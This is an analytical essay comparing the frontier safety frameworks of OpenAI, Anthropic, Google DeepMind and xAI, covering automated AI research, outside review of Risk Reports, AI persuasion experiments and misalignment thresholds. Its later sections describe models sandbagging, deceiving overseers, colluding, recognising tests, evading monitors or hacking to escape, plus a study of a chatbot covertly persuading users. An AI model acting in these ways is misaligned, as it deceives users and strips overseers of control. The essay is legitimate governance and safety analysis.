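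OpenAI does not apply its criteria evenly. The clearest exception is automated AI research, which it calls AI self-improvement. OpenAI explains that it tracks this domain because the risk is plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. It does not claim that the risk is easy to measure, and even describes the acceleration it fears as "hard-to-track". Yet when OpenAI announced the framework, it described Tracked Categories as areas with "mature evaluations".

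Automated research is difficult to measure, but developers have some ways to measure it. Besides running tests, Google checks whether its own research is speeding up, because it reasons that no outsider is likely to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. This is sensible, but it detects an acceleration only after it has begun. OpenAI has also distinguished between two related models. In November 2026, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below that level, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported.

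Self-improvement is also an exception because OpenAI tracks it even though its harm would be indirect. OpenAI leaves some other capabilities, including those related to misalignment, in its Research Categories because they do no direct harm but could undermine the safeguards against other dangers. Faster research does no direct harm either, and OpenAI's concern is that new risks could emerge faster than its oversight can handle. OpenAI could reply that a runaway acceleration might be impossible to reverse. That seems a good reason to track self-improvement, but it means that OpenAI let the seriousness of a danger outweigh the difficulty of measuring it, as critics want it to do elsewhere.

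Chemical weapons are a smaller exception. OpenAI groups them with biological weapons in one category, prioritizes the biological tests and uses those results as indicators for both. If an indirect measure is good enough for chemical weapons, OpenAI should at least explain why none would work for its Research Categories.

These exceptions suggest that the criteria guide OpenAI's decisions but do not determine them. OpenAI describes the overall process as a "holistic risk assessment", after which it "may decide" to track or research a danger. In both cases it tracks more than a strict reading of the criteria would require, so the exceptions do not suggest that it bends them to avoid commitments.

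That judgement has not yet led OpenAI to promote a Research Category. In May 2026, it repeated its nuclear argument almost word for word and set no nuclear tier. Its *Safety* news page listed no new Preparedness Framework between 7 October and 9 November, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers the same three Tracked Categories as in April 2025.

Nineteen months may be too short to build a good test for some of these dangers, and the rewrite OpenAI announced in August could still change the list. But over the same period OpenAI went from having no model at Critical to releasing two that it rated Critical for cyberattack. It also promised in 2025 to share summaries of its findings on the Research Categories where feasible. If it published the results of its periodic reviews, outsiders could see whether a category still lacked a reliable test or OpenAI had given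 it little attention.

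## The case for replacing fixed thresholds with published risk assessments

OpenAI treats the difficulty of measurement as a reason to keep some dangers off its list of thresholds. Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that even the dangers on its own list were too hard to measure for a fixed threshold to trigger a fixed response, and that it would be better to publish its reasoning about each one.

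Until then, Anthropic's policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability level, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards ready or pause development and deployment. It called these sets AI Safety Levels. It defined the third, ASL-3, in detail and activated it in May 2025, but left the higher ones largely undefined. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund point to an exception to the promise to pause, a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards.

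### Why Anthropic gave up on fixed lines

Anthropic (2026) found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its main example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were harmless. But passing those tests did not show that a model would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

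When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards, so the ambiguity did not leave the public unprotected. But Anthropic had also hoped to use crossed thresholds as evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, and an uncertain result was unlikely to persuade many of them.

The higher levels would also have been hard to meet. Anthropic expected them to require protection against state attackers, and RAND describes its own top security standard as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have filled in the blank levels with easier requirements, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

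Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023 and led the rewrite of Anthropic's, describes enormous pressure under the old policy to find that models hadn't reached a threshold or that safeguards were on track. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop alone, which would have hurt the company greatly with little visible benefit to the public. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he says he felt the pressure.

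That is useful evidence for the version of the selection argument about incentives, because it comes from someone who worked on the policy. But it is about how a company judges its models against a threshold, so it is weaker evidence of how the company chooses which dangers to list.

Karnofsky also believes that safety goals work best when staff can just about reach them. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak (to trick into ignoring their safeguards), a difficult but achievable goal that required many departments to cooperate. Anthropic could not have achieved security against the best state attackers without pausing model development, perhaps for years, so that target mostly encouraged projects that were unlikely to succeed. He compares this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when he aims for his personal record than when he aims for the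 world record.

### Plans and recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still listed as the current version on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026), separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wants governments and other developers to adopt the industry recommendations, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

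| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry | Compulsory outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much likelier to cause a catastrophe | No |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced groups, with much stronger security | No |
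| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Describe the systems, monitoring and risk in Risk Reports | A strong argument that AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much likelier | No |
| Automated AI research | Log critical development work, and pursue security and alignment projects | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, company insiders and the AI systems themselves | Yes, if the public report is significantly redacted |

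Anthropic's recommendations and its own plan differ most in the last row of the table. It recommends controls that would make it hard for even a company's chief executive to get around internal rules on using AI. Its own plan only includes recording critical work and using AI to look for worrying behaviour by insiders.

Many of Anthropic's plans come from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of non-binding goals. One goal was to build a system that could find at least as many serious jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to look for them. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would reach this goal by January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it did so in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. So a company can still do difficult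 work to meet a goal that carries no penalty, although Anthropic chose this goal and judged the result itself.

Anthropic makes three more commitments that depend on its rivals:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon reach the automated-research threshold that it has reached or is about to reach, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
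- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that threshold can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their safety, and delay if it has to.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

A single close competitor releases Anthropic from the first commitment, and a single careless competitor releases it from the second. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either commitment applies. Neither commitment covers a model that is dangerous only in biology.

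### What a Risk Report adds

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. In each report, Anthropic has to explain how it chose the dangers it assessed, present its evidence, describe its safeguards and judge how much risk remains. It must then explain why the benefits justify that risk.

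If Anthropic thinks that the risk from the whole industry is high but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to it, it must also compare itself with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide.

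A Risk Report also places a modest obligation on Anthropic, which must either keep its safeguards as the report describes them or track and report noteworthy departures.

Published risk assessments give critics specific claims to challenge. The misalignment case in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests on eight numbered claims, including that Anthropic has considered enough threat models. The report then lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A company that announces only that its model is below a threshold has to disclose much less of its reasoning.

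Anthropic has also used the reports to disclose embarrassing facts. In the August report, it revealed a gap in its biological safeguards, which The Next Web covered under the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

But the reports are not always convincing. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said the February report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) later revised its review to cover changes that it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. The process worked roughly as its supporters hope, but only because an outsider with access to unpublished material reviewed the report.

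### When an outsider has to look

No rule required that review. Outside review is mandatory only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the automated-research threshold, and is "significantly redacted". A report counts as significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can decide whether a report meets that definition. At least 200 employees see the full text and can object if they think the public version leaves out too much.

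Suppose a new model could replace the rare experts who know how to design a novel pathogen, but was no better at AI research than the model before it. Anthropic might reasonably redact most of its biological evidence because the details would help an attacker. The public could not then check the company's conclusion, and no outside reviewer would be required to. The same is true of a model that became much better at sabotage. Anthropic doesn't have to include a section on cyberattack, nuclear weapons or persuasion in its risk assessments.

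When the rule does apply, Anthropic must show every section of the report to at least one outside reviewer, including the sections on biology and misalignment as well as automated research. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. They publish their findings, including whether the redactions were reasonable. However, Anthropic asks them to judge whether it gave enough information about the risks it identified. They can point out a risk that Anthropic missed, but they are not asked to look for one.

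It is unclear whether the review rule applies now. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic based its November finding that it had met the research threshold on what it expects from future models, and did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, to have met it. Since the rule depends on the models in a report, Anthropic could consistently say that it has met the threshold and that no model in its next report is highly capable. That would be strange for a rule meant to take effect at this point, and Anthropic says it is still "evaluating the implications".

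The redaction condition may also matter soon. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. A Risk Report with similar gaps would probably count as significantly redacted.

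Anthropic has allowed more outside review than its policy requires. Early in 2026 it gave METR an unredacted report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's.

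Since April, the Trust has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report. It had not requested one for the August report, and Mowshowitz thought it should at least do so for the next one. Karnofsky himself would ideally set the threshold for compulsory review somewhat lower. He says Anthropic set it so high because outside review is new and gives the reviewer a lot of power, and because the company ran out of time to refine it. The first reason was fair in February but is weaker now that METR has completed several reviews.

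### The Centre for the Governance of AI's assessment

Williams and Freund, who give their own views and not the centre's, initially disliked the new policy but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could retain its promise to pause and follow through, which would mean falling behind. It could retain the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. They prefer the third option because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than make commitments it won't follow.

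Williams and Freund still think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model that poses unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible alarm, and they don't expect the same reaction to a Risk Report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends deployment. These losses worry them less than they worry some critics, because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asks whether the change broke Anthropic's promises, and Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic had let people think the commitment was firmer than it was.

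The main worry is that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own commitments without publishing anything like a Risk Report. Google DeepMind has not done this so far, since its April revision kept the existing type of threshold. OpenAI's rewrite will be a better test, because OpenAI now has more to gain from looser rules.

Williams and Freund also suggest commitments that Anthropic could have made alone without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys a model above a certain capability level. I think this is their best criticism, because the collective action problem that explains why Anthropic won't promise to stop while its competitors continue is no reason to avoid promising a board vote.

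### Missing domains under the new policy

Publishing risk assessments partly addresses the criticism that frameworks leave out some domains. A company can no longer avoid discussing a danger just because no model has crossed a threshold, and Anthropic now has to explain how it chooses which dangers to cover. It has also written at length about misalignment, for which there is no agreed test.

But the new approach makes Anthropic's omissions harder to defend. OpenAI can say that it has no threshold for nuclear weapons because a threshold needs a reliable test. Anthropic can cover a risk in a Risk Report without such a test, by writing that it is unsure and explaining why. Yet it dropped nuclear weapons and cyberattacks in the same revision that introduced the reports. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new text, and guess that Anthropic no longer thinks these dangers are likely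 to be catastrophic. In the first report, Anthropic said that it was focusing on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks".

Anthropic's commitments in the remaining domains vary in how binding they are, since it still promises to maintain real protections against chemical and biological weapons. But it does not promise to stop in any of these domains if it finds the risk too high, except under the conditions about competitors.

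Karnofsky hopes that a company will judge its models more honestly when crossing a threshold has less serious consequences for it. A change Anthropic made in 2026 raises doubts about this. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set a threshold for novel weapons that covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams. In May, Anthropic changed this to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic reported in August that its models might give relevant attackers significant help but did not meet the new definition.

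That looks like moving the threshold just before a model reached it. But the May version lowered the amount of harm required, from far more than COVID-19 caused to about as much, so a model might not have crossed the old threshold. Crossing it would also have required Anthropic only to extend its existing protections and advise policymakers, so Anthropic had little reason to cheat. I read the change as a sincere attempt at a better definition, but an outsider cannot confirm that.

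On 30 November, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is a point in favour of discretion, since the pause came nine months after the company stopped promising to pause. But the policy doesn't say what should trigger or end such a pause, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it resumes releases too early.

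Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by February 2027. Anthropic could add a section on cyberattack without defining a threshold or promising to pause, so the difficulty of measurement would not justify leaving the subject out again.

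## Is persuasion severe and measurable enough for a threshold?

Persuasion is a useful case for studying how companies choose thresholds, because OpenAI removed its persuasion levels in April 2025 and Google DeepMind added one five months later. Researchers have since measured AI persuasion in large experiments and found that current models can out-argue champion debaters. They know much less about whether this skill could cause a catastrophe.

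### The scale OpenAI deleted

OpenAI (2023) made persuasion one of the four tracked categories in its first Preparedness Framework. Very persuasive material, such as a polished podcast or a one-to-one conversation with a grassroots campaigner, normally takes people a lot of effort. OpenAI worried that a model could produce anything up to its own level of skill with almost no effort, so it compared models with human persuaders.

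| Level | As persuasive as | OpenAI's concern | What the rules allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Negligible | Release |
| Medium | "typical human-written content", or a conversation with a random person | A large, cheap, moderately skilled workforce for campaigns and scams | Release |
| High | "a country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections | Further development, but no release |
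| Critical | Content that could "convince almost anyone to take action" against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets | Neither |

The last column applies to models with their safeguards on. If a model scored High without safeguards, OpenAI could still release it once safeguards lowered its score to Medium. OpenAI described all its levels as speculative and expected to refine them.

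OpenAI could therefore release o1 and several other models that it rated Medium. It replaced the category with usage rules and misuse investigations, and said it would also rely on its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave.

These measures may well catch a lot of abuse. But as OpenAI describes them, none depends on how persuasive a model is, so they would not tighten if the next model were twice as persuasive as the last. Besides political persuasion, the removal also affected deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access), because OpenAI had placed its tests for them in the same category. The 2025 framework has no category with either name, although two of its Research Categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, cover some kinds of deception.

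Anthropic has never had a persuasion threshold. In version 2 of its policy, it acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be risky but said the capability was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments.

### Google's exploratory level

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI. The level covers only misuse, so it would not apply to a model that manipulated people for its own purposes.

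The second condition makes the level hard to reach. A model could be more persuasive than any human and still fall below it if nobody could show that severe harm was likely to result. Google has set a lower level, called a Tracked Capability Level, for weapons but not for manipulation, though it says it may add more of these levels.

Google recommends security level 2+ for a model that reaches the manipulation threshold. This level is meant to stop company insiders and well-resourced groups without state backing from stealing the model's weights. Google doesn't recommend a higher level because, it says, manipulation causes harm more slowly than other dangers and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. For example, if thieves used a stolen model to run an influence campaign, social media companies would have time to remove the accounts and journalists to expose the campaign.

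Google recommends the same level of security for its manipulation threshold as for its weapons and cyberattack thresholds, so in this respect it treats manipulation as an equal danger. The slowness of the harm is less reassuring when there is a deadline, such as an election. A campaign that changes people's minds over six weeks can decide a vote in the seventh, and exposing it a month later usually won't reverse the result.

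Like Google, xAI tests for harmful manipulation, which its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes among the capabilities the company assesses under its own framework.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who are good at persuasion. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something non-political.

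The researchers gave the human persuaders a lot of help. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the policies they expected to argue most persuasively. The debaters did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for a second experiment after eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

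| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points, against control) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders did better than the AI average.

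The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accuracy seemed to matter less, since the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

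That last finding weakens Google's argument about social defences, at least if the argument relies on people spotting falsehoods for themselves. Defences that depend on journalists or social media companies might still work.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21 pence.

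But the effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

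### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

People rarely debate policy with a chatbot for 14 minutes unless they are paid to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built their own chatbot, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of the participants into three groups.

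For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against one group's views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The covert arguments shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no vote for a $1,500 monthly payment, this corresponds to 1 percentage point for the covert arguments and 21 for the open conversation. The 1-point change is too small to distinguish from zero, although the covert effect across the full set of questions was barely statistically significant.

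The chatbot had few chances to persuade participants about basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the group had come across the subject, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered it. When the chatbot raised basic income, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions changed no more.

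The tenfold gap probably overstates the lasting difference. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, when it was strongest, whereas the covert arguments had reached people at various times over eight weeks. In a side experiment on attitudes to social media, the effect of a directed conversation fell by about 40% in three weeks.

It is also unclear how much a determined company could sway people. The researchers chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, so a chatbot would probably be less persuasive on abortion or in a presidential election. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, telling it to be subtle. A company could train a model specifically to persuade, or have it raise politics more often, though the latter would be easier to notice. Even with the subtle version, participants were slightly more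 likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

### What Google measures

Google DeepMind's researchers measure efficacy, which is whether people change their beliefs or behaviour, and propensity, which is how often the model uses manipulative tactics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants made decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements after either talking to the model or reading one-sided cards.

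The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as steering people towards a riskier investment. In one version of the experiment they also told it to use manipulative tactics, and in the other they told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies in the first version contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% in the second.

But the manipulative version was usually no more effective. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief, while attacks on other groups were associated with larger ones. The model had the most influence over investments and the least over supplements. Results in India often differed from those in the other two countries.

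If manipulative tactics add little to a model's persuasiveness, training them out would make the model more honest but not necessarily much less persuasive. A test for such tactics would therefore be a poor substitute for a threshold based on persuasion itself.

Google's threshold relies mainly on efficacy. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the company's test of Gemini 3 Pro on 610 people in the UK. The report found the model more persuasive than the cards used for comparison on most measures, but not significantly more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results did not come near the alert threshold.

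Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the largest effect on beliefs was an odds ratio of 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and again below the alert threshold. If, for example, 20% of the people who read the cards changed their minds (odds of one to four), an odds ratio of 3.6 would raise the share to about 47%.

That sounds like a large effect, but the model card doesn't give the odds ratio that would trigger an alert, so an outsider can't tell how close the model came. Google has since released Gemini 4, so the February figure no longer describes its strongest model.

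The comparison with cards is another limitation, because almost any good conversation, including one with a human canvasser, might be more persuasive than a set of cards. OpenAI's deleted scale had a better benchmark in this respect because it compared models with the people whose work they might replace.

### Where a 2026 model would fall on the deleted scale

Current models would have been hard to place on OpenAI's 2023 scale if the company had kept it. They are clearly more persuasive than the Medium benchmark. One of OpenAI's examples for that level was a conversation with a "typical randomly-assigned individual". Hackenburg and colleagues tested almost exactly that and found that the AI changed opinions by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for random members of the public.

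But a model would have stayed at Medium until it matched a "country-wide change agent", the standard for High, and it is not obvious what OpenAI meant by that phrase. Presumably it meant someone like a party leader or the head of a national movement. If the comparison is about skill, 2026 models probably qualify. They beat world-class debaters and professional canvassers, and there is little reason to think a party leader would do much better than a champion debater in a 14-minute text conversation with a stranger.

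Chatbots probably don't have as much influence as party leaders. A party leader is powerful because millions of people already listen to and trust them, and no experiment has shown that a chatbot has that kind of following. The basic income study suggests that it would be difficult for a chatbot to gain such influence by stealth.

OpenAI's definition supports the first reading, because it refers to how persuasive the model's content is. Its reason for the threshold, that such a model could dramatically affect elections, supports the second. On the wording alone, High seems slightly more likely, but a company that wanted to stay at Medium could have reasonably argued for that rating. It could also have pointed out that the definition required models to be "empirically comparable" with a change agent, and that nobody has run that comparison.

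The Critical threshold is much easier to rule out. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, which is impressive but far from the threshold's "almost anyone". Persuading people to give a few more pence to a well-known children's charity is also very different from persuading them to act against their own interests.

If the model had been rated High, OpenAI could have continued developing it with security suited to that level, but could not have released it until safeguards brought the rating back to Medium. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards might not have been enough, since the experiments used publicly available models, including its own GPT-5.4.

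The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when it was made slow and brief, but few customers would want a chatbot that took a minute and a half to send 50 words. OpenAI could have trained its models to refuse to argue for political positions, but this would also have affected students preparing for a debate. Because the models persuade largely by supplying information, it is hard to block persuasion without also blocking useful answers.

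OpenAI would more likely have rewritten the definition of High, as it had reserved the right to do. It would then have had to explain publicly why a model that could beat champion debaters was safe to release. It avoided that explanation by removing the category.

The timing gives some support to the critics who said that OpenAI was dropping a risk just as its models approached it. Many of the conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' study took place around November 2025, about seven months after the removal. The decision mattered because under the old rules OpenAI would have had a difficult case to settle within a year. The timing doesn't show that OpenAI foresaw the results, and its models were still rated Medium when it made the decision.

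### From changed opinions to severe harm

None of these experiments measured anything close to OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which counts only casualties and economic damage. Persuasion would have to cause such harm indirectly, for example through mass fraud or by getting an official to reveal secrets. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that a misaligned model could win over its auditors.

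OpenAI's definition also fits political harm badly. Most people would consider it severe if a covert campaign decided a national election, but the campaign might not kill anyone or cause a measurable financial loss. The definition would then exclude it because of the type of harm, however large the harm was. This is probably the best objection to OpenAI's decision, and better experiments would not resolve it.

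The effect of AI persuasion on an election depends heavily on how many people the model reaches. As a rough example, suppose a company controlled the chatbot used by a third of voters, and covert persuasion moved 1% of those users from one candidate to the other. The second candidate's share of the vote would rise by a third of a percentage point, and the margin would change by two-thirds of a point. That could decide a very close election but not most others.

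An open campaign that moved 21% of the people it spoke to could have the same effect by reaching about one voter in 60 just before polling day. Both figures are probably too high for a real election, where people hold firmer views than on basic income. Even so, text messages from openly partisan AI canvassers may be a bigger danger than secret instructions to a popular chatbot. Political campaigns already send billions of texts each election cycle.

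To connect the experiments with severe harm, researchers would need to know how often people have persuasive conversations with AI outside experiments, whether the effects last until people vote or spend their money, and what happens when both sides use equally persuasive models. Velez and colleagues think future assessments should measure how often these conversations happen. According to Anthropic figures they cite, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, even though the midterms were only weeks away.

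Laboratory tests can't supply all of this evidence. Akbulut and colleagues point out that causing participants real harm would be unethical, so they used invented charities, investment funds and supplements. King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in the study does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. The missing evidence would have to come from sources such as records of fraud losses, investigations of influence operations, or trials in which a campaign sends AI messages to randomly chosen voters and later checks who voted.

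Biological weapons thresholds have this gap too. Companies do not test them with real attacks, so they combine indirect tests with an account of how an attack would unfold. But a company can test a model on each stage of making a weapon, whereas the path from a changed opinion to a catastrophe depends on how voters, journalists and rival campaigns respond.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for removing a threshold that would have blocked releases, but a weaker one for dropping the domain from its framework. Persuasion is now one of the easier abilities to measure, and Google has published the materials for its human studies. OpenAI could compare each major model with human persuaders and publish the results without committing to halt releases.

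Even a good threshold would do little about misuse by the company that owns the model. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. A company that did this deliberately would also be the one writing the safety case for its model. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers had become more political, since covert persuasion has to show up in what the chatbot writes.

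Their results also give some support to OpenAI's more recent argument that monitoring after release may suit manipulation better than testing before it. Nobody can measure how often a product persuades people before it has users. But outsiders can judge that monitoring only if OpenAI publishes what it finds, including how often its models produce arguments for political positions and how many people they reach.

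## Can misalignment and deception be given a threshold?

The danger from misalignment comes from the model's own conduct, so it depends on propensity (what the model tends to do) as well as on ability. A company testing whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen can safely assume that somebody will ask for that help, but it can't assume that a model able to disable its monitors will try. If the model never tries, it is harmless in this respect, while a less capable model that tries at every opportunity may not be.

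Propensity is much harder to test than capability, which a model can demonstrate by solving a difficult problem once. Good behaviour in a thousand situations doesn't establish how the model will behave in others. The model may also have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Training against the test can then backfire, because the model may learn to recognise tests instead of learning to behave well.

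### What four companies chose to measure

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have each tried to deal with this in their frameworks.

| Company | What it measures | Where the line is | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ability and propensity, in several Research Categories | No line | Stricter safeguards for models rated High or Critical in another domain |
| Google | Stealth and situational awareness | Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" | Periodic risk assessment, and internal approval before external release or high-risk internal use |
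| Anthropic | Reliance on the model, its access, and some capacity for subterfuge | The model could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much likelier | A description of the risk in Risk Reports |
| xAI (2025) | Dishonesty on a benchmark called MASK | A rate of one half | The model must score below the line before deployment |

Four of OpenAI's Research Categories relate to misalignment. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. The others are autonomous replication, sandbagging (underperforming on tests), and undermining safeguards, which includes deceiving overseers and colluding with other models.

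The responses that OpenAI lists for the first three mostly change its rules for other domains. If a model sandbags, OpenAI will find a test that overcomes this or assume a cautiously high score. If a model is High or Critical in any tracked domain, OpenAI's listed response to long-range autonomy is to require a report on safeguards against misalignment. The report can argue that:

- the model cannot carry out the harmful task by itself;
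- it applies human values even in unfamiliar situations;
- it reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm;
- people and other AI systems would detect and stop the harm;
- the model lacks the access it would need.

Only the arguments about values and instructions depend on the model's propensities. The others could hold even if the model were hostile, so OpenAI can make a case for safety without first solving the measurement problem.

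OpenAI requires no misalignment safeguards for a model that is mediocre at biology, hacking and AI research but very good at deceiving its overseers. OpenAI presumably thinks such a model could do little direct harm. That is plausible, but a deceptive model could hide how good it is at hacking.

OpenAI's replication category covers only severe harm that a model causes without using abilities from the tracked domains. If a model spread by breaking into other companies' computers, OpenAI would treat that as a cyberattack risk. This avoids counting the same danger twice, but a model trying to escape its developer would probably have to hack something, so few realistic cases are left in the replication category.

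Google chose to measure two abilities a misaligned model would need. Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting in which the model runs, and stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. The threshold is stricter than most because its wording, "cannot rule out", means that uncertainty about whether a model has reached the level counts as reaching it.

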